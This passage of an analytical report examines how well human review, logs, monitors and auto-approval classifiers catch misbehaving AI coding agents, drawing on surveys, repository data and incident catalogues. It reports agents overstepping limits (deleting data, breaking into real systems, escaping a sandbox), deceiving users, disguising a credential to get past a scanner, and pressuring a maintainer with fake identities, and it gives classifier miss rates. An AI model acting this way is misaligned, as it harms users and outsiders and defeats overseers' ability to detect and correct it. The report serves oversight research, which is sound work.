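But comment counts miss anyone who reads a change and merges it without commenting, as Duma and colleagues point out. They analyzed 39,122 comments, which is exactly the number of general discussion comments in the AIDev dataset. AIDev stores formal verdicts and comments on particular lines in separate tables, so the count may also leave out people who only clicked "approve" or commented only on the code. The data are also concentrated in a few projects. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of the 2,807 projects supplied half of the pull requests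 and that one supplied 8,913, more than a quarter.

In projects that receive changes from both agents and people, which allow a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's. So a lack of recorded human review isn't unique to agents' work. But about 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2 percent on changes written by people. Counting every human comment as review would therefore overstate how much evaluation took place.

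*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the 14 percent for changes written by people. At least in these projects, people seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unread.

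Agarwal and colleagues also sorted accepted changes by who took part in the review. The table's first row is well above 12 percent because the table averages across projects over the whole period, including the early months.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
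| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The second row is more worrying if the person who started the agent counts as the author of the change rather than as the agent's supervisor. Authors who review a change are checking their own work, so on this reading agents' changes get much less independent review than people's do. If the person counts as a supervisor, their review is independent, and agents' changes get more independent review than people's. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

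The person who started the agent may be useful for safety oversight, since they may be the only one who saw it work. They answered any permission prompts and can open the agent's log, while a colleague who joins later usually sees a finished diff. But although they have the most access to evidence of overreach, they want the task finished and may have told the agent to hurry, so they perhaps have less reason than anyone else to look for it.

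Projects also choose which changes to read. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41 percent of their restructuring work and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that maintainers are sorting changes by perceived risk. That makes sense for the code, because a poor test rarely breaks a product, but much less sense for the side effects of the agent's work. An agent writing a test can run the same commands and use the same passwords as an agent fixing a bug.

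### What reviewers comment on

Even when reviewers check a change, they may write little about it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22 percent, had review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the typical pull request, whether written by an agent or a person, had no comments on any line of code.

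The comments that reviewers do leave are mostly about whether the code works and is tidy. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 line-level comments on agents' changes into twelve themes. The largest theme, functions and logic, accounts for 38.5 percent of the comments. Restructuring, documentation and style together account for another 36 percent, and security, safety and reliability for 2.9 percent.

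In about 10 percent of the comments, reviewers ask the agent to undo something, such as by restoring a file it should have left alone. This is more than three times the share about security, and probably the clearest sign in these records of spillover into safety oversight. Reviewers notice unrequested changes when they appear in the diff, which is consistent with the survey answers about scope. None of the twelve themes covers what the agent did while writing the code, partly because reviewers commenting on a line of code are unlikely to ask about things like where the agent got its password.

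These percentages are rough, since the model chose the same theme as a human annotator 79 percent of the time. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments by AI reviewers, which are common in this dataset, so some of the 2.9 percent may not reflect human attention.

### Whether security changes get a closer look

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 agent pull requests that dealt with security, such as fixes for vulnerabilities or new login checks. Reviewers appeared to treat these much more strictly. The security pull requests received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for others, and typically stayed open for almost four hours, compared with about seven minutes. Among closed pull requests, maintainers merged 61.5 percent of the security ones and 77.3 percent of the others.

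Most of the gap in merging disappears once size enters the comparison. Siddiq and colleagues used the length of the description as a stand-in for the size of the change:

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three quarters of the security changes had long descriptions (over 69 words), and maintainers reject changes of all kinds more often when the description is long. Among changes with long descriptions, the rejection rate was still 6.8 percentage points higher for security changes. Length could explain part of this gap too, since the group has no upper limit and security changes had especially long descriptions. Security changes in this group also took about three times as long to close as the others, so reviewers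 probably do take some extra care with them.

Siddiq and colleagues argue that reviewers are especially wary of security work by agents, because agents' security changes were merged 15.8 percentage points less often than their other changes, while the gap for people was only 4.3 points. But most of the agents' gap comes from the size of the changes, so the comparison would be more convincing if it matched agents' and people's changes by size.

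The effect, whatever its size, concerns changes whose titles or descriptions contained security terms, which is how Siddiq and colleagues found them. Reviewers could read those terms too, so they were in a similar position to the people in *Less is More* who were told to look for security issues. Overreach isn't labeled this way, and in the invoice example the pull request would be described as fixing a rounding error.

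### Whether reviewers grow careless

The low-prevalence experiments suggest that a reviewer who keeps seeing acceptable work will start to miss problems. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Habituation at the Gate*, using the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

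Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. I don't find that argument very strong, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents all received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect of experience remains after adjusting for the size of the change. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

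This result is compatible with the growing share of agents' changes that get any human review, because a project may assign reviewers to more of its agents' changes while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. Neither trend shows whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of the problems. Measuring that would require knowing how many problems the changes contained, as with the permission prompts.

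### Where self-reports and records disagree

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 82 percent said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it enters the codebase (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overwhelmed. The 82 percent figure does not obviously serve that interest, which makes it a little more credible.

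That figure is much higher than the 16 percent that Duma and colleagues counted in public projects, but the two numbers measure different things. Companies pay their reviewers, and a manual review may not leave a comment. It may also not be thorough. In the LeadDev survey, 58 percent said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's consequences could reach. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code. Half also admitted to sometimes approving code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

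The LeadDev survey also bears on the earlier assumption that employers eventually learn whether approved work was correct. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, and 24 percent said they track no measures of code review. Employers will still learn of many defects from customer complaints. But if most firms don't count the mistakes that reviewers let through, hardly any will count side effects that leave the product working.

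Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, using matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Sixty-one percent said they require more evidence before approving AI-written ones. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change while they still had doubts, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), respondents said they would be more likely to defer or reject an AI-written change if nobody had explained it, tested it and taken responsibility for it.

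The records support this only in part. In January 2025, the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved agents' changes less often than people's (31 percent versus 38 percent). By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 points more often. Rahman and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. People may sincerely want to hold AI to a higher standard but fail to do so when the code is hard to follow.

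The sources agree much more closely on what reviewers look for. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they mostly intervene when an agent has misunderstood the task, usage records show interruptions mainly to correct or redirect the work, and GitHub comments are mostly about function and tidiness. These sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement is decent evidence that daily review focuses on the result. They cannot show how often reviewers noticed a side effect and dealt with it privately, because a developer who refuses a command and changes a password has no reason to comment on GitHub.

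### Beyond software

Most of this evidence comes from programming, partly because that is where agents were used most. The Decoder reported that, in Anthropic's February figures, software development accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls on the company's public interface. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for at most a few percent. Those shares may have changed considerably since then.

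Programming is also unusually easy to review because reviewers have diffs, version control and automatic tests. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found the best sign of spillover among developers who inspected diffs. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before approving an action. An agent that emails suppliers or updates sales records often leaves nothing comparable, so its reviewer may have only the final report to check.

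Customer service may be an exception, because the conversation is much of what the company is paying for. A supervisor checking service quality will therefore read what the agent told the customer. That could catch some of the faults in the airline tests, such as an unauthorized offer of compensation or a charge the passenger never agreed to. It would not show which other customers' records the agent opened during the call, unless the supervisor also had a list of the agent's tool calls and a reason to read it.

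## Who noticed when agents misbehaved

Surveys and usage records show what reviewers look at, while incident reports can show what people found and how. Sometimes a user saw the damage, sometimes a reviewer spotted a problem in the finished work, and sometimes someone found it in the agent's log. Customers mostly pay for inspection of the finished work, so problems found in other ways suggest what that inspection would miss.

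### What users noticed

The largest collection comes from people complaining online. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts about AI systems acting deceptively or against their users' wishes. They collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so most included some record of the conversation.

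Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a language model to narrow 3.4 million posts to 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on how convincingly it showed scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behavior such as ignoring an instruction. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least 5.

Of the 698 cases, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor, or the report raised some doubts about credibility. The scoring model agreed well with two human experts on 52 test posts, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of only some cases.

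Even so, ordinary users in the collection do catch agents misbehaving, often because something valuable has gone missing. One user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. People can notice losses like these without any skill at reviewing, but by then review can only help repair the damage.

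Other users noticed the misbehavior while the agent was still working but could not stop it. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another published malicious packages to a public software registry and kept going after its user objected. The user then could not remove the packages because the agent had created a login problem.

Deception sometimes lasted much longer. A Kimi agent failed to start the Claude model its user had requested and pretended to be that model for seven hours. For months, Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits, when it had no such teams to send them to. Both users could read the false statements all along but had no reason to doubt them.

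Agents also admitted what they had done in at least six of the 26 examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list by type of behavior. In three of those six, the agent did so after the user confronted it. Andrew learned about the stranger on the gym waiting list in much the same way. But a confession isn't very good evidence, since a language model may agree with an accusation because the user made it. Confessions are also an odd basis for oversight, because an agent that meant to conceal something would not offer one.

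Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, partly because programmers keep backups and earlier versions of their code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that misunderstanding may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming. The distinction matters a great deal for judging the agents' motives but less for judging review, because customers want to avoid losing photographs whatever the cause.

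The Centre has continued the count under the name Loss of Control Observatory. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, people reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number. The original study had found 319 in the 32 days to March 12, so the monthly count apparently fell and then recovered, unless the observatory changed its method.

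### Whether the finished work would have shown it

People posting on X rarely say whether anyone had reviewed the agent's work. Anthropic's internal incident log has the same gap, but its cases are detailed enough to consider what a reviewer could have seen. They include three from earlier in this report: the deleted remote branches, the uploaded login token and the attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic also gives several examples adapted from the log. The last two columns below are this report's judgments, not Anthropic's, and are based on how each action works.

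| What the agent did | Would the finished work show it? | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted remote branches | Only if the reviewer compares the branches with an earlier list | A colleague whose branch is missing |
| Uploaded a login token | No | Someone who reads the agent's log or searches the cluster for credentials |
| Attempted migrations on a live database | It might show the migration code, but not where the agent ran it | The database's administrator |
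| Searched files for other tokens after a login failed | No | Someone who reads the log |
| Tried to delete the job whose name best matched the user's description | Yes, if the user's own job is still running | The owner of the wrong job |
| Skipped a failed safety check to deploy software | No, as long as the software works | Someone who reads the log |

Of the three original cases, deliverable review is most likely to catch the deleted branches. In Anthropic's adapted version, the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own computer. The agent damages the same repository the user wanted changed, so a user who inspects the result has a fair chance of noticing. If an agent deleted the same branches while fixing a bug, the reviewer would be reading the fix and would have little reason to check the list of branches.

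The borrowed token is the hardest case for a reviewer to notice, because a program that uses one can produce exactly the same output as a program that uses a proper login. The attempted migration falls in between. Programmers usually store migration code with the rest of the project, so a careful reviewer might see it and ask where the agent had tested it. But if the attempt failed, even a full comparison of the database before and after would not reveal it.

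Cases like these also come to light because people who know what to look for notice them. Someone had to refuse or flag each of the 52 that Anthropic used to test auto mode. Anthropic's employees work on AI agents for a living, so they presumably recognize overreach more often than most customers would. The 52 cases would not include any action that an employee approved and nobody questioned afterwards.

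ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, describes another incident at Anthropic, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's sessions or the extra agents, so people learned of the problem only from the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had only read files, probably nobody would have noticed.

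### A reviewer who refused the code

Review of finished work stopped one of the most serious known attempts at harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could attack a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

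This is decent evidence that people can resist deception when they can see the harmful part. However, the maintainer had advantages that a commercial reviewer often lacks. Maintainers of public projects know that strangers sometimes send malicious code, and keeping it out is part of their job. A manager checking the work of the company's own agent starts with more trust and usually wants the work finished. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

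The maintainer reviewed the agent's code and refused it, which protected the project but did not alert AISI. The behavior began on July 25, and the institute's security team learned something was wrong on July 28, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found the malicious code change in one run, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten of them.

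### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Each case has separate scores for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

Both scores use a four-tier scale based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behavior. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier, using how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing for overreach, and how hard the behavior would have been to discover reliably for deception.

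This scale measures how closely someone would have had to look to notice the misbehavior, rather than the size of the loss. An agent that deleted a valuable folder in full view would score low on deception despite doing great damage, while an agent that concealed a skipped test might score much higher even if the customer lost very little. This makes METR's approach useful for judging commercial review.

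Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

That condition excludes a lot of real use, since few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or checked such logs. Five in 44 also can't be read as the share of misbehavior that a careful user would miss. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of agents, which turned up more than 100 cheating solutions. METR picked the most interesting ones after a quick look. Another 21 incidents come from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, three from OpenAI and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

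The finding about logs has a related weakness, because the incidents came from developers and evaluators who can read agents' records. A case in which an agent undetectably erased its record would be very unlikely to enter the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or not reported them. The 44 cases are therefore evidence that logs often contain enough to expose an agent, but not that they always do.

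The catalogue is somewhat more encouraging for spillover than it might seem, because customers have their own reasons to want cheating caught. But they may still need the log to find it, especially in cases like the five that could have fooled a user on closer review.

### Monitors that read the whole record

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in reading the logs. It uses a language model to check about 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic. The model is given everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. This monitoring has uncovered agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, using other copies of a model to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. When OpenAI described the system, it had not detected sabotage or scheming.

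The monitor reportedly flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. If so, employees of an AI company noticed only part of the misbehavior in their own sessions with these agents. But matching the employees' reports is an easy test for a monitor, because the behavior people notice in passing is likely to be the most conspicuous. A monitor could catch all of it and still miss misbehavior that is better hidden.

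Even OpenAI's checks had gaps when agents began working for much longer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that was trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI uses, but the contest's rules called for a public pull request. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the result publicly.

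The result was good, so a reviewer who checked only whether the training method worked would have approved it. This overreach was easy to see because the agent published it. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later records cited it.

In another case, a scanner blocked an agent's command because it contained a login credential, and the agent disguised the credential to get the command through. The agent explained this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Anyone who read those comments could have caught the workaround, but a check applied to one command at a time could not detect the purpose of the sequence.

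OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, an agent explored its owner's other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, an agent issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill, but the command timed out. A judge who weighed attempts more heavily than outcomes might have rated both cases as more severe. The test also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch failures nobody has found.

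### Intrusions that nobody noticed for months

The clearest evidence that serious harm can go unnoticed comes from Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking abilities. In each test, a model had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. In one case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

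The earliest of these intrusions happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken into another company, not in response to a complaint. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after the search began. The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months, but Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

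When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did catch part of one attack. Its automatic security checks removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model uploaded it, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the company detected the intrusion itself. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defenses, which most organizations don't have. IST also asks who else the agents may have affected. The question is especially important for harm to outsiders, because a customer's review rarely extends to someone else's computers.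 Such harm goes unreported if the victim doesn't notice it and nobody reads the agents' log.

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, because it skipped the transcripts that contained it, not because a reader misunderstood them. The company discovered those transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

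Reviewers can also miss misbehavior by accepting what a model writes about its situation. Anthropic tested whether newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the three incidents from July. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's analysts made a similar mistake in July, when they described the incidents mainly as operational failures, relying partly on what the models had written about their beliefs. After further experiments, the analysts concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that the analysts should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

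A correct warning helps only if someone takes it seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. Those reviewers were checking training tasks, not an agent's behavior, but reviewers of agent logs face much the same choice when most warnings turn out to be about harmless behavior.

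All these intrusions happened in hacking tests with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar. They are better evidence about detection, since a company with the full transcripts and strong reasons to care did not notice the intrusions until it looked for them.

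### Why incident reports cannot give a miss rate

An incident enters these collections only after somebody has noticed it, so the number of known incidents that users, reviewers and monitors each discovered is a poor measure of how well each works. Eastern Eye (2026) puts the observatory's count for 2026 at more than 1,600, and notes that a case must be noticed, recognized as important and reported publicly before it counts. Most cases came from software developers. The count would leave out people whose employers forbid posting transcripts and people who never realized that the agent had misled them.

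Let $N$ be the number of incidents that actually happen, $n$ the share that someone notices, and $r$ the share of noticed incidents that reach a public collection. The number in the collection is then

$$R = N \times n \times r$$

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that $R$ was 698. If one in ten noticed incidents reached their data, people noticed about 7,000. Agents could have caused 10,000 incidents, of which people noticed 70 percent, or 700,000, of which people noticed 1 percent. The posts on X would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether review was working well or hardly at all.

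Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The monthly number of incidents in the study rose 4.9-fold, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, which suggests that more than general chatter was growing. But agents also became more common over those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't separate more frequent misbehavior from wider use or better reporting.

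Searching every record in a defined group comes closer to measuring a miss rate, because it also finds incidents that nobody had noticed. In the best example so far, Anthropic's searches found four intrusions that apparently neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed before. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, zero noticed out of four would be compatible with a true rate of noticing as high as 53 percent. The same partner also built all the tests involved, so the four intrusions may have been missed for the same reason.

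Comparing two methods of detection can help too. Suppose a monitor finds 200 incidents in a company's sessions, and employees independently report ten, all of which are among the monitor's 200. The employees then noticed about 5 percent of what the monitor found. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. If $M$ is the number of incidents the monitor finds, $E$ the number employees report and $B$ the number found by both, the estimated total is

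$$N \approx \frac{M \times E}{B}$$

The formula gives a total of 200 for these invented numbers, which would mean the monitor missed nothing. That is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the incidents employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than others. Conspicuous incidents are probably easier for both to catch. Ten reports are also a small sample. Even if they were typical of all incidents, a monitor that misses a quarter of incidents would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time. OpenAI's reported result is encouraging, but it has the same limits.

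A company could find out what its commercial review misses by auditing a random sample of logs from finished tasks, including those that reviewers approved without comment, and checking which problems the reviewers had already reported. If agents overreach in one task in a thousand, the company would need about 30,000 logs to find 30 cases. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their tool costs two cents per run, so the automated reading would cost about \$600. Long programming sessions would cost more, and people would still have to check whatever the tool flagged.

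## Automated approval of agent actions

Auditing finished logs finds harm only after it has happened. The companies that sell coding agents now also offer software that checks an agent's actions before they run, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. According to *Permission modes*, in Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

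Customers want automated approval mainly because approving each action by hand is slow and stops agents from working overnight. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. Auto mode's check screens for harm, not for mistakes in the result. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the computing the check uses. These subscribers therefore get some safety oversight at no extra charge, whether or not they want it, which makes automated approval the clearest case of spillover so far.

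### What each system checks

Auto mode lets most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder run without review. Users can also write narrow rules that allow particular commands. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and connections to outside services, goes to the classifier, a second language model.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, partly because including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. As a result, the classifier often can't identify where the agent got a piece of information.

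Auto-review uses a sandbox to limit the files and networks Codex can reach. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit its project folder and run local commands without review. When Codex asks to do something outside it, such as contact an unfamiliar website, a second agent approves or refuses the request. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer usually gets the relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and Codex's actions. It can also look up missing context.

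*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, where its authors work. The agent took 9,280 of these within the sandbox, without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

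Much of this gap is reasonable because the sandbox keeps the agent from reaching a live database and deleting it. The agent can still damage files it has permission to edit, so customers need deliverable review for those files.

In the invoice example, neither system would normally review the search that turned up the administrator's password if the agent searched only the project's files. Both would probably review the login to the live database. Codex's reviewer would have an advantage in that review because it could receive the output showing that the test database had rejected the agent's own login. Auto mode's default rules forbid scanning credential stores for usable logins, but they allow the agent to read a project's settings file and send a credential to the service it belongs to. It is unclear from the published rules whether the prohibition or the permission would apply here.

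After a refusal, both systems give the agent a reason and tell it to look for a safer approach. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic's software ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

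### What the rules forbid

Both companies want to stop agents from leaking private data, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible destruction. Auto mode had more than 20 default rules in March, and its documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action. These include granting someone new permissions, changing live systems and running a command that would also affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster.

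Some of auto mode's newer rules protect other forms of checking. They block an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, disabling tests that guard security, or writing to the stored record of its session. An automated approver can therefore help preserve the evidence that deliverable review and trace audits depend on.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. Someone reviewing the finished work might have noticed the third problem,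 but the first two would have caused harm before any review.

### The developers' own tests

The published tests differ so much that they can't rank the two systems:

| System | Test set | Dangerous actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections involving code execution, stolen secrets or uploads | 99.3% |
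| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of all types | 90.2% |

Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions, or 17 percent. These aren't a random sample of overreach, since each is a case that somebody noticed. Even if they were, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Auto mode did considerably better on synthetic leaks. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, but the gap is a reason not to assume that Auto-review would catch 90 percent of real overeager actions.

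The 17 percent miss rate partly reflects a decision about how often to interrupt the agent. Auto mode first uses a fast filter, then has the classifier reason more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Adding the second stage reduced these false alarms to 0.4 percent and raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

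Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through one more dangerous action. If each false alarm costs the customer \$1 in delay, the second stage is worth having as long as the extra dangerous action does less than about \$800 of damage. But a customer who doesn't expect to pay for harm to outsiders will leave that harm out of the calculation, and a company selling agents has a commercial reason to weigh false alarms against missed dangerous actions the way its customers would.

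Trębacz and colleagues took requests from real sessions that OpenAI employees had approved and found that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of them too. This rate measures convenience and, like the high approval rate among human users, can't show how many dangerous actions got through.

### Why the flagged sessions are not a fair trial

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions, using the flagged ones from May and June described earlier. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

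Sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had mostly chosen it or worked for companies that had. They may have been more skilled, or had better backups and tighter access controls. Users may also have kept manual approval for dangerous work, as Anthropic advised. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well.

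The flagging is another problem. Anthropic's safety systems chose which sessions to examine, and they might not flag the two modes in the same way. For instance, they might flag many auto mode sessions because of actions that the classifier then blocked. These invented numbers show how that could produce the published percentages with no difference in safety:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
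| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions | 159 | 417 |
| Share of flagged sessions with that harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The comparison might also understate auto mode's benefit, because agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. But the grading may favor auto mode if the model that rated the sessions tends to overlook the same harms as the classifier. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so readers can't judge how much of the gap might be due to chance.

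The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, particularly alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. A proper trial would randomly assign users to a mode and count harm in all their sessions. If serious unrequested harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions under manual approval and auto mode reduces it by 60 percent, the trial would need about 30,500 sessions in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. It would need more in practice because sessions from the same user resemble one another. Anthropic could have run such a trial by switching users over in random order as it made auto mode the default.

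### Tests by outsiders

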